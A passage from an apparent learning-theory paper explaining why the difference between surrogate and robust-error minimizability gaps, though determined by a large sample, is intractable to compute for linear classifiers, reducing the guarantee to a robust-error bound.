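A sample rarely determines either minimizability gap individually. For $B\ge\rho$, however, (24) needs only the difference between the two gaps, which equals the best surrogate risk in the class minus the best robust error. A large sample determines both. By (22), the lowest average surrogate loss on the sample is close to the best surrogate risk. Earlier work cited by Diakonikolas and colleagues shows that learning the best robust error takes essentially as many examples as learning without an attacker. But computing it from the sample requires finding the lowest robust error on the sample, which is the same intractable problem as before.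 So for linear classifiers, the difference is intractable to compute even when the sample is large enough to determine it. A learner who wants an upper bound on the difference needs a lower bound on the best robust error. The only one available without further work is zero, which reduces the guarantee to a bound on the robust error alone, as in (25).
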